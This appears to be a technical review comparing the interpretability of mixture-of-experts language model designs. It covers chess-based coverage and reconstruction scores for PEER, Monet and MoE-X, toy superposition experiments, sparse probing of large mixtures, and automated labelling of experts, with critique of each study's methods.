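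A comment on the post points out a problem that also applies to Monet. A model that can use several units at once and is trained only to predict text can store meanings in combinations of units. One unit might mean "dog", another "cat", and both together "bird". Inspecting each unit separately would miss "bird". The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts occur together more often than chance predicts. Related concepts also occur together in ordinary text, so the check would have to distinguish those pairs from combined meanings. The check would be even harder in Monet, because a head that selects two halves from each list always runs four experts together.

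## When the designs are tested side by side, which is the most readable?

Only one published comparison appears to include PEER, Monet and an ordinary mixture of experts, and its coarse designs were the most readable. Yang and colleagues (ICML 2025) trained language models on chess games and checked whether individual neurons tracked the pieces on the board. Mixtures that used 2 of 8 large experts scored higher than a dense model, while PEER and both versions of Monet scored lower than the dense model. This counts against the strong claim, but the models differed in much more than expert size.

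### Why chess gives a ground truth

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a model of ordinary text should represent, so a neuron that looks meaningless may be polysemantic, or it may represent something the researcher hasn't thought of. For chess, researchers can write such a list in advance. A chess model reads only the moves, as text such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", so it has to keep track of the pieces to predict legal moves.

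Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned this into a test for sparse autoencoders. Their list has 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, such as "a white knight on f3". A program can replay a game and work out which properties hold at each move without human judgement. The chess model they studied predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

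Their two scores treat each unit as a yes-or-no detector. A unit counts as on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. Its precision $P$ for a property is the share of "on" positions in which the property holds, and its recall $R$ is the share of positions with the property in which the unit is on. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage takes the F1 score of the best unit for each property and averages these over all 768 properties:

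$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{g}\,\max_{i,\,t}\;F_1(i,t;g)$$

Here $g$ is a property, $i$ is a unit and $t$ is the threshold. A coverage of 1 means that every property has a unit that detects it perfectly.

Reconstruction measures whether the units together reveal the whole board:

1. On one set of games, the researcher lists every property that each unit detects with a precision of at least 95%.
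2. On a separate set of games, the researcher predicts that a property holds whenever any unit listed for it is on.
3. The score is the F1 between the predicted pieces and the real ones, averaged over positions.

Coverage and reconstruction can depend on different neurons. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 30% of positions. Neuron A is on in 10% of positions, all of which have the knight, so its precision is 1, its recall is one third and its F1 is 0.5. Neuron B is on in 45% of positions, including every position with the knight, so its precision is two thirds, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. Neuron B gives the higher coverage despite its lower precision. Only neuron A counts toward reconstruction, and other narrow detectors can fill in the positions it misses.

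For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues tested a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from the correct answers and can combine all the model's activations. It scored 0.98 on both coverage and reconstruction. The model therefore has nearly complete information about the board, so a low score for its units means that the information is hard to read from individual units. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 on coverage and 0.85 on reconstruction, while autoencoders for a model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01.

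### The chess results

Yang and colleagues applied these scores to the hidden neurons in the sixth layer of eight-layer models. They report matching the number of active parameters across all the models. The dense feed-forward layer had 4,096 neurons, and each of the two coarse mixtures used two experts of 2,048 neurons. "Switch" is an ordinary mixture modelled on Google's Switch Transformer. The comparison also included dense models with other activation functions, including SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues designed to make neurons more readable.

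| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Switch, 2 of 8 experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
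| MoE-X, 2 of 8 experts | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The designs have nearly the same loss on chess, so these results are weak evidence about which one predicts best. Their readability scores differ much more. MoE-X has a clear lead on reconstruction, but its coverage is only 0.004 higher than Switch's, and Yang and colleagues report no repeated runs that would show whether a gap that small is noise.

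MoE-X supports the weak claim because it is easier to read than the dense model with the same number of active parameters and has a slightly lower loss. But an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, with no parts designed for readability, already achieves about half of the improvement in reconstruction and nearly all of the improvement in coverage.

### How MoE-X works

Yang and colleagues based the design on a preliminary study of dense chess models, in which they varied the width and sparsity of the hidden layer. Lengthening the token vectors raised coverage, but keeping them at 512 numbers and widening only the hidden layer, from 1,024 neurons to 8,192, raised it more efficiently. The widest model reached a coverage of 0.53.

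That is higher than any score in the main comparison, including MoE-X's. MoE-X has 16,384 neurons in each layer, twice as many as the widest dense model, but runs only 4,096 of them per token. If the two experiments are comparable, running more neurons improved coverage more than storing more did. A mixture would then give better readability for the same computation, but would not be the most readable design overall.

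Yang and colleagues varied sparsity by replacing GELU, which lets small negative values through, with ReLU, or by keeping only the largest activations. Greater sparsity usually raised coverage, with larger gains in larger models, but the sparsest settings weren't always the best. In the main table, the dense ReLU model scored lower than the dense GELU model on both measures, which doesn't fit this finding well.

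MoE-X applies both lessons to a mixture. Its eight experts provide width. It makes activations sparse by switching the experts to ReLU and having the router select the experts that it estimates will have the fewest active neurons.

Counting the active neurons exactly would require running every expert, which would defeat the purpose of a mixture. MoE-X estimates the number from statistics of each expert's input weights. For expert $j$, let $\bar{w}_j$ be the average of its neurons' input weights and $v_j$ their variance, taken separately for each of the 512 input dimensions. For a token $x$, the neurons' values before ReLU then have approximately this mean and variance:

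$$\mu_j = \bar{w}_j \cdot x, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = v_j \cdot x^2$$

where $x^2$ is the vector of squared entries. If the values follow a normal distribution, the share of them above zero is $\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives the expected number of active ones. The router scores each expert by

$$s_j = 1 - 2\,\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j)$$

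which is 1 if no neuron would be active and −1 if all would be. It keeps the two highest scores and turns them into weights that add up to one.

For example, if $\mu_j/\sigma_j$ is −1 for one expert, about 16% of its 2,048 neurons should be active, or 325. If the ratio is −1.5 for another, about 7% should be active, or 137. Their scores are 0.68 and 0.87, so the second expert ranks higher, but their weights are close, at 45% and 55%.

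Across 5,000 sentences, the router's scores correlated with the real number of active neurons at below −0.95, so the estimate works well despite the crude assumption. Training also adjusts the experts' weights through these scores. When using an expert more would improve the model, training can raise that expert's score by making its activations sparser.

But an expert can have few active neurons without being useful for a token. An expert with no active neurons would get the highest possible score and contribute nothing. The prediction loss and a load-balancing term presumably keep experts from becoming this inactive.

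### Which part produced the gain

Yang and colleagues trained the chess mixture with and without each of the two changes.

| Experts | Router | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Ordinary | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| GELU | Sparsity-aware | 0.404 | 0.740 |
| ReLU | Ordinary | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| ReLU | Sparsity-aware | 0.428 | 0.840 |

ReLU accounts for almost all of the gain in reconstruction. It raises the score by 0.095 with the ordinary router, and the new router adds another 0.011. Neither modification changes coverage much. The new router alone lowers it by 0.02, and the two together raise it by 0.004.

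The number of active neurons follows a similar pattern. With GELU experts, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in the two selected experts are active. With ReLU experts and an ordinary router, about 313 are active, and the sparsity-aware router reduces this to about 166. After ReLU had removed most of the active neurons, nearly halving the rest had little effect on readability.

The drop from 4,091 to 313 also exaggerates the difference that affects the scores. Where ReLU gives zero, GELU gives a small negative number, and the chess scores count negative values as off. Replacing those values with zeros would leave the scores almost unchanged, so ReLU must help by changing what the neurons learn during training.

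Yang and colleagues also plotted the neurons' input weights in two dimensions. Four of MoE-X's eight experts formed separate clusters, which they associate with interpretable topics. But the router uses each expert's average input weights, so training may separate the experts because that helps routing, whether or not their neurons are interpretable.

### Starting from a trained dense model

Yang and colleagues did not train MoE-X from scratch. They used upcycling, which means building the mixture from the weights of a dense model that has already been trained. Their reason is that an expert in a 2-of-8 mixture learns from only about a quarter of the tokens, and that coverage keeps rising with training even after the loss has levelled off. A mixture would therefore look less readable than a dense model simply because its experts had had less training. An appendix shows how much this choice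 matters:

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, with continued training | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X scores only 0.049 higher than the dense model on reconstruction when trained from scratch, compared with 0.232 higher when upcycled from dense weights. The extra training steps alone don't explain the larger gap, because the dense model gained much less from the same number of extra steps. Upcycling and the mixture-of-experts design seem to work well together, but the experiment doesn't show why.

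This check supports only a reduced form of the weak claim. MoE-X trained from scratch still scores higher on both measures than the dense model without continued training, but Yang and colleagues don't report the from-scratch model's loss, so it may predict less well than the dense model.

The problem is more serious for PEER and Monet, which may have been trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues don't say whether those models, or Switch, started from dense weights as MoE-X did. Switch probably had the same training as MoE-X, because its scores in the main table are identical to those of the GELU mixture with an ordinary router in the ablation. PEER and Monet can't be upcycled in the usual way, by copying the dense layer into every expert, because none of their experts are shaped like a dense layer. If they did start from scratch, then MoE-X and Switch, the only two designs that scored higher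 than the dense model in the main table, were probably also the only two with a head start.

MoE-X from scratch is then the fairer comparison. Its reconstruction score of 0.657 is still higher than the horizontal Monet's 0.528 and PEER's 0.426, but its lead over Monet shrinks from 0.312 to 0.129. Even this comparison may favor MoE-X, because the argument about undertrained experts applies far more strongly to PEER than to a 2-of-8 mixture. To match the other models' active parameters, PEER would need about 4,096 one-neuron experts per token. With a pool of a million, each expert would learn from about 0.4% of the tokens on average.

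### Do product keys explain the low scores?

Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low scores of the finest designs. PEER and Monet both choose experts with product keys, so an expert's routing score depends partly on the scores of other experts in its row and column of the grid. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that this prevents experts from working independently, which they regard as a requirement for interpretability.

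PEER's grid could plausibly lower an expert's precision. When a position calls for two experts, say one for a knight on f3 and one for a bishop on c4, the grid can force a third expert's score up to the level of the lower-scoring of the two. The router may then select the third expert even though its concept is absent.

However, a selected PEER expert isn't necessarily active. Each expert has its own input weights, so its activation can still be near zero when its concept is absent. PEER's experts also share no weights, whereas each Monet expert shares one of its two halves with each of 1,022 others. If dependence between experts were the main cause, Monet should do worse than PEER on both measures, but both versions of Monet have higher reconstruction scores.

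*CartesianMoE* (2024) offers indirect support in Monet's case. Its layer routes each token through two sets of small experts in succession, so that each pair, with one from each set, acts as an expert. The design is meant to make experts share knowledge, which is the opposite of what interpretability researchers want. But the sharing comes from reusing the small experts in many pairs, as Monet does, not from the way PEER stores its keys.

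Yang and colleagues did not test their hypothesis experimentally. They could have given PEER an ordinary router, which would be feasible with a smaller pool of experts, or added product keys to Switch. The dense ReLU, GEGLU and SoLU models have no router, yet they also scored lower than the dense GELU model, so a design can score below that baseline for reasons unrelated to product keys.

### Other differences between the models

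Models with equal active parameters can still differ in total parameters. Switch and MoE-X have four times as many feed-forward weights as the dense model. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of experts for PEER or Monet, so their total sizes are unknown. Monet runs all its expert halves for every token, so if all of these were counted as active parameters, it had about a quarter as many feed-forward weights as Switch.

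Having more units can by itself raise the scores, because coverage picks the best unit for each property and a larger pool has more candidates. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096. Pool size may explain part of the lead of Switch and MoE-X over the dense model. If PEER had the largest pool, its low score is more surprising.

Units that are very rarely active have a disadvantage on coverage, however. With 24 pieces on the board, the average property holds in about 3% of positions. An expert that the router selects in 0.4% of positions would miss most of those, so its F1 for such a property couldn't exceed about 0.22, even with no false positives. Reconstruction largely removes this problem because many narrow detectors can together cover one property, yet PEER was even further behind the dense model on reconstruction. Rarity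 therefore can't be the whole explanation. It can still hurt reconstruction, though, because an expert that is active only a few times in the sample can look precise by chance and then add false pieces to the reconstructed board.

Yang and colleagues also don't say what they counted as a unit in Monet. For mixtures, they scored each neuron's activation multiplied by its expert's router weight. This works for PEER, where each expert is a single neuron, and for Switch, where every neuron belongs to one expert. But in Monet's horizontal version, 512 experts share the same neurons, so a unit could be a stored neuron, a neuron in one pairing of halves, or the router weight of a whole expert.

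The choice matters because Park and colleagues claim that Monet's experts are monosemantic but make no such claim about its neurons. Their evidence comes from router weights and from removing large groups of experts, so a low score for neurons would not contradict anything they measured.

Yang and colleagues chose the sixth layer because reconstruction peaked there in an ordinary GPT-style model. PEER or Monet may represent the board differently and be most readable at another layer. Herbst and colleagues avoid this problem in their study of large models by choosing the best layer for each model.

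The list of properties is also narrow, covering only pieces and squares. Karvonen and colleagues found autoencoder features that respond to a rook threatening a queen, or to a move that blocks a check by creating a pin, anywhere on the board. A neuron like that has a single clear meaning but would score badly on this list. Karvonen and colleagues also included such strategic properties in their own list, but Yang and colleagues left them out. And because Yang and colleagues' list has only 768 items, the chess results can't show whether a very large pool of experts helps with the long tail of rare concepts in language, where one would expect it to help most.

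These problems weaken the case against small experts more than the case for MoE-X. PEER has the smallest possible experts and still scored low, so extreme granularity alone doesn't make units readable. But the comparison doesn't show that shrinking experts makes them less readable, because no two models in it differ only in expert size.

### MoE-X on ordinary text

In their language experiments, Yang and colleagues trained dense GPT-2 models, Switch models and MoE-X on FineWeb, a collection of web text, for about 33 billion tokens. They did not include PEER or Monet. The table gives perplexities on four test sets.

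| Test set | GPT-2 small | Switch small | MoE-X small | GPT-2 medium | Switch medium | MoE-X medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
| LAMBADA | 32.71 | 27.63 | 28.11 | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

Switch does better than MoE-X in five of the eight comparisons. At the small size, MoE-X does better only on WikiText-103, and at the medium size each model does better in two comparisons. The changes that make MoE-X readable therefore worsen its predictions little, if at all, at these sizes.

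Both mixtures have lower perplexity than GPT-2 throughout, but here they also use more parameters per token. The small mixtures use 180 million and the small GPT-2 uses 124 million, while the medium mixtures use 555 million and the medium GPT-2 uses 354 million. The results therefore can't establish that MoE-X predicts better than a dense model for the same compute, which the weak claim would require for language.

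To measure readability, Yang and colleagues picked 1,000 neurons at random from one layer of each model. For each neuron, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read 20 passages that activated it and wrote a short description of it. Llama then used the description to judge which of 200 other passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The activating passages came from the whole range of activation strengths, so a neuron couldn't score well if its meaning was clear only when it activated strongly. This makes it a harder test than the lists of top tokens that Park and colleagues showed for Monet.

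MoE-X small did about as well as an autoencoder for GPT-2, and MoE-X medium did better. The autoencoder came from layer 8, the layer used for the small models, so the medium model's lead may be partly due to its size. The neurons that Yang and colleagues describe respond mainly to surface patterns, such as currency symbols before numbers, ordinal numbers like "1st", and times of day.

The chess results give less clear support for the MoE-X abstract's claim that the model surpasses autoencoders. An autoencoder with 4,096 features reached a coverage of 0.45 in the preliminary study, while MoE-X reached 0.428 in the main table. Yang and colleagues base the claim on a comparison at equal total parameters, for which they also trained a version of MoE-X that uses four experts per token.

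Their size matching is doubtful in at least one case. They compare this autoencoder, attached to a dense model with 2,048 neurons per layer, with the dense model of 8,192 neurons, and say the total parameters are similar. Excluding embeddings, the wide model has about 75 million weights, while the smaller one has about 25 million and a single autoencoder adds only about 4 million.

### Replies and later tests

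Park and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the chess results, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison with both PEER and Monet.

In the closest later test, by Mankash and colleagues, a standard mixture was less readable than their dense model. The mixture is fine-grained, with 768 experts of eight neurons each and 38 in use per token. It has an ordinary router that scores every expert and doesn't use product keys. This suggests that product keys aren't needed to explain why a mixture of small experts can be less readable than a dense model, though Mankash and colleagues scored the layer's outputs, not its hidden neurons.

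They also ran an experiment that helps explain why different tests of a mixture can disagree. They generated artificial data from 32 hidden causes. Each cause produced two noisy patterns of bits, and each model had to predict the second pattern from the first. In their own design, each expert writes to a separate part of the output. It predicted 97.8% of the bits correctly, as did a dense model and a standard mixture.

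In both mixtures, the choice of experts carried about 3.0 of the 3.5 nats of information needed to identify the hidden cause among 32 equally likely ones. But individual parts of the standard mixture's output combined more causes than those of the design with separate outputs. The standard mixture therefore looks well organised when judged only by its router, and mixed when judged only by its output. Monet's good results came from its router weights and its poor ones from hidden activations, so both sets of results could be correct.

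## Do ordinary mixture models become more monosemantic as routing gets sparser?

Neurons in ordinary mixtures seem easier to interpret than neurons in dense models, but there is only weak evidence that sparser routing is the cause, and whole experts still respond to many unrelated things. Ordinary mixtures are the real test of the strong claim because engineers built them only to predict well.

### A toy model with 100 features

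Chaudhari and colleagues adapted the toy models of Elhage and colleagues to mixtures. Each input is a list of 100 numbers, one per feature. A number is zero when its feature is absent and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a few hidden dimensions and has to rebuild it. Every version has 20 hidden dimensions in total, but the mixtures split them among experts and use only some for each input.

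| Model | Dimensions per expert | Experts used | Routing sparsity | Dimensions used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 1 of 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 5 |

Each expert is a small version of the dense network. Expert $e$ compresses the input to $h^e = W^e x$ and reconstructs the input as $\text{ReLU}((W^e)^{T} h^e + b^e)$. The output is a weighted average of the selected experts' reconstructions.

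Column $i$ of $W^e$ is the direction that expert $e$ gives to feature $i$. Its squared length is about 1 if the expert fully represents the feature and 0 if the expert ignores it. Adding up the squared lengths, written $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$, therefore counts the features in the expert. Dividing by the expert's number of dimensions, $m$, and averaging over experts gives the number of features per dimension:

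$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $k$ is the number of experts used per input and $p_e$ is how often the router uses expert $e$. An expert that stores eight features in five dimensions scores 1.6, and any score above 1 means superposition.

The dense model had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts grew, because two features can interfere only if the same expert stores both. In a smaller example with 20 features and six dimensions, the dense model learned 10 features, any of which could interfere with any other. Three experts with two dimensions each learned 8 features between them, and features in different experts couldn't interfere. Here, "more monosemantic" means only less superposition, so the result doesn't show whether any neuron responds to only one feature.

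The dense model also reconstructed the input better than every mixture. Its loss was lower by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable without sacrificing performance. However, the dense model uses four or five times as many dimensions per input, so the experiment can't settle the weak claim about models with equal compute either.

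Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the fall in superposition to "network sparsity", their name for routing sparsity. But the three mixtures all use 20% to 25% of their experts. The main change from 4 experts to 20 is that each expert gets smaller, so granularity increases. Taken at face value, the trend among the mixtures is evidence that smaller experts reduce superposition, but it is little evidence about the effect of sparse routing.

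The formula may also account for part of the fall in the score. Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average router weight. The two are equal when one expert runs per input. When five run, the probabilities add up to 5 but the weights add up to 1. If the score was computed from the weights, dividing by $k$ makes it five times too low.

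Another of their experiments does vary routing sparsity. It used two or three features, always ran one expert of a fixed size, and increased the number of experts from one to the number of features. Superposition generally fell, and so did the average loss. This fits the strong claim at a small scale, but superposition has little benefit in a network with as many experts as features.

Superposition remained common once features outnumbered experts. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 networks with 100 features and 10 experts of 10 dimensions each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature without interference, and 387 represented only one that cleanly. The router tended to choose an expert when the input contained the feature that expert represented cleanly. Experts with one clean feature handled 9.6% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained that feature, and 67% of inputs that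 contained only that feature.

They also show that a mixture could in theory avoid superposition completely by having an expert for every possible combination of features. With 100 features and at most five present at a time, it would need about 75 million experts.

### Probing 12 language models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same trend in six dense language models and six mixture-of-experts models. They tested 58 concepts, such as whether a token is a verb, is a superscript in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), is part of a loop in code, or contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it.

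Herbst and colleagues used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from only the $k$ neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples. A probe with $k = 1$ should do well if the concept has its own neuron. If the model spreads the concept over many neurons, the probe should do poorly at $k = 1$ and improve as $k$ rises to 64. They trained probes on every layer of the dense models and on every expert of the mixtures, and reported the best F1 score for each concept.

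The mixtures scored higher in all four concept categories, and their lead was largest at $k = 1$, where they were often close to their best possible score. To check whether the lead was just due to the mixtures having more parameters, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. OLMoE scored much higher, although the two have about the same number of total parameters and OLMo-7B uses about seven times as many per token.

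Routing sparsity also seemed to matter. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts, scored higher than comparable dense models but noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Herbst and colleagues infer from this that the sparser routing favoured by scaling laws also makes models more monosemantic. They suggest that the next generation of models may be "inherently transparent by design", though they don't claim that today's experts are fully monosemantic.

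### How the method favours mixtures

The probes for each expert in a mixture used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter before probing, but this filtering can inflate F1 scores as well as make the task easier. A classifier that answers "yes" to every token has an F1 score of 0.67 on balanced data. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are LaTeX superscripts, the same classifier scores 0.95, even if no neuron in the expert distinguishes superscripts from anything else.

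Herbst and colleagues don't mention rebalancing the examples after filtering. If they didn't rebalance them, choosing the best expert for each concept would favour experts whose tokens were split most unevenly between examples with and without the concept. That imbalance would also explain why a single neuron was often enough, since routing would already have sorted the examples by concept.

The filter also shrinks the samples. An average expert in Mixtral receives 1,250 of the 5,000 tokens, while one in Qwen3-30B-A3B receives about 310. A quarter of each expert's tokens are used for testing, which is about 78 per expert in Qwen3.

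Small samples can inflate the reported score because it is the best of many candidates, and the mixtures had far more candidates. OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts. Suppose every candidate had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent. By luck alone, the best of 32 layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 82%, and the best of 6,144 experts, each tested on 78 tokens, would score about 95%. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing the best candidate, so luck probably raised their scores somewhat.

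A good single-neuron probe shows that a neuron responds to a concept, but not that the neuron is monosemantic, because it may respond to other things as well. If a neuron fires on digits and also on a rare kind of legal phrase, the phrase will hardly ever appear among the test tokens, and the neuron will look like a perfect digit detector.

The inference about sparsity faces a separate problem, which is that the six mixtures differ in several ways at once.

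| Model | Experts used per layer | Routing sparsity | Neurons per expert | Experts in the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 14,336 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.125 | 2,880 | 768 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 0.09 | 1,536 | 1,848 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.06 | 768 | 6,144 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 0.06 | 1,536 | 3,055 |

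Sparser models in this group tend to have smaller experts and more of them. Mixtral's experts have nearly 19 times as many neurons as Qwen3's, while the probes of Qwen3 had 24 times as many candidate experts. Different companies also trained the two models on different data. If granularity or the number of candidates were the cause, rather than sparsity, the models' scores would differ in the same direction.

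Two pairs of models in the table could help separate the effects of granularity and routing sparsity. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b use the same fraction of their experts, but gpt-oss-20b has much larger ones. Qwen3 and GLM-4.7-Flash have nearly equal sparsity, but GLM's experts are twice as wide. Herbst and colleagues don't examine either pair for an effect of expert size, and the models' different training data would complicate the result.

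The evidence that mixtures are easier to interpret than dense models is stronger than the evidence that interpretability improves as routing gets sparser. In the chess experiments, which scored neurons on all positions and not just the routed ones, an ordinary 2-of-8 mixture was also easier to interpret than a dense model. But its experts were about as coarse as Mixtral's and its routing about as dense, so the result doesn't support the idea that finer experts or sparser routing would help further.

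### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated each expert as a single unit. They reasoned that if an expert's neurons are fairly monosemantic and its tokens are related, the expert as a whole should have a recognisable function.

They automatically labelled about 1,100 experts from OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3. For each expert, they ran two million tokens of text through the model and picked the 40 short passages in which the expert's weighted output, $g_j \lVert u_j(x)\rVert$, was largest at some token. A language model read 20 of these, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A language model then used the label to separate 10 of the remaining passages from 10 in which other experts were active. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and Qwen3's scores were the highest.

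The labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues patent and legal documents, and a third supplies the vocabulary of role-playing games. A Qwen3 expert completes descriptions of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in tasks this narrow rather than in broad subjects. This is consistent with the results of Park and colleagues, who found no experts in OLMoE that favoured one exam domain.

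To test whether the labels predict what experts do, they chose 30 OLMoE experts and had a language model write 20 new sentences for each from its label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, which should activate the expert, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They then ranked all experts in the layer by how much their outputs directly raised the target's score.

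The router consistently selected the labelled expert on sentences written for it, which would rarely happen by chance. The other two results are weaker evidence. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight, but OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score is automatically in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router didn't select the labelled expert about 80% of the time, but an expert chosen at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time.

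Herbst and colleagues used a linear approximation to calculate each expert's direct contribution to the target word. They call this a causal check, but they did not block or change any expert. Ternovtsii and Bilak provide stronger evidence of the same kind, though in a much smaller model. When they replaced the output vector of an expert for place names, the probability of place names nearly halved, while results on control prompts did not change.

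The labels also leave out most of what an expert processes. Each OLMoE expert handles one token in eight on average, and role-playing games make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. The role-playing expert's label describes the few tokens on which its output is largest, but most of the tokens that reach it are common words such as "and" and "of".

Herbst and colleagues' measurements show this gap between what experts receive and what they produce. They sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 groups of related tokens and compared each expert's distribution over these groups with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the expert's distribution matches the average, and 1 means the two don't overlap. The role-playing expert scores 0.10 for the tokens it receives and 0.42 for the tokens it promotes. The bracket-closing expert scores 0.07 and 0.35.

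One of Herbst and colleagues' failed labels described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.". The same expert also completed "Answers", "jungle", file paths and web addresses. Herbst and colleagues blame the low score of 0.46 on the labelling model, but it could also mean that the expert has several functions, which a summary like this can miss.

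### Experts as collections of unrelated features

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that experts normally have several functions. An expert might specialise in one coherent domain made up of many related features, or in a set of largely unrelated features. They call the second kind superposed specialisation.

To test this, they used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select each expert. They had a language model describe all the features, sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. A perfectly coherent expert's features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 randomly assigned features would cover 16.6 on average.

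So the experts are only slightly more coherent than chance. A score of 1 is too strict a standard for coherence, since features of a single broad subject such as computer code could easily fall into several neighbouring clusters. The examples are stronger evidence of incoherence than the scores. One expert responds to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

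Lasy and colleagues also retested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under stricter conditions. They drew positive examples from everything the router sends to an expert, not just from the passages with the strongest output. Only 15% of the examples were positive, roughly the share of tokens an expert receives, and the scoring model had to match the context as well as the word.

| Method | OLMoE | gpt-oss-20b |
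|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Herbst and colleagues' labels | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Lasy and colleagues warn that these scores aren't directly comparable with the original scores, which came from a test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Still, Herbst and colleagues' labels did little better on OLMoE than always answering "yes", and 19% of them scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. The method finds what an expert does most strongly, which poorly predicts when the model uses that expert.

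RouterInterp builds each description from 45 features, and its higher scores show that people can understand much of the routing. But if a description lists many separate uses, the unit it describes is polysemantic.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training would produce such experts. The first is the logic of superposition on a larger scale. Recipes and C++ code rarely occur together, so one expert can handle both with little confusion, whereas two related subjects would often interfere. The second is load balancing. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to split each subject among many experts to spread the tokens evenly. This reason should matter less for a model trained on large, varied batches, and OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens.

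Their account is compatible with the toy study because the two measured different things. Chaudhari and colleagues measured how features share space inside an expert, while Lasy and colleagues measured which features the router sends to it. An expert could give every feature its own neuron and still handle both spices and preprocessor directives. Sparser routing could therefore make neurons more monosemantic while experts stayed polysemantic, in which case Herbst and colleagues' inference from readable neurons to readable experts wouldn't hold.

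### Why routing need not follow subjects

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace specialisation to the vectors that the router receives. If $P$ is the router's weight matrix and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of two tokens, the difference in their scores obeys

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert$$

Tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and usually the same experts. Wang and colleagues derive a tighter version that counts only the directions in which real vectors vary most, and they confirm the pattern in five models. But tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores, which is consistent with the unrelated features that Lasy and colleagues found in the same expert.

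On this account, experts match the subjects people recognize only to the extent that the model's vectors do. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated mostly the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers as the vectors began to reflect context. In deep layers of some models, prompts on unrelated subjects activated almost identical sets of experts, but the sets diverged once the models began generating answers.

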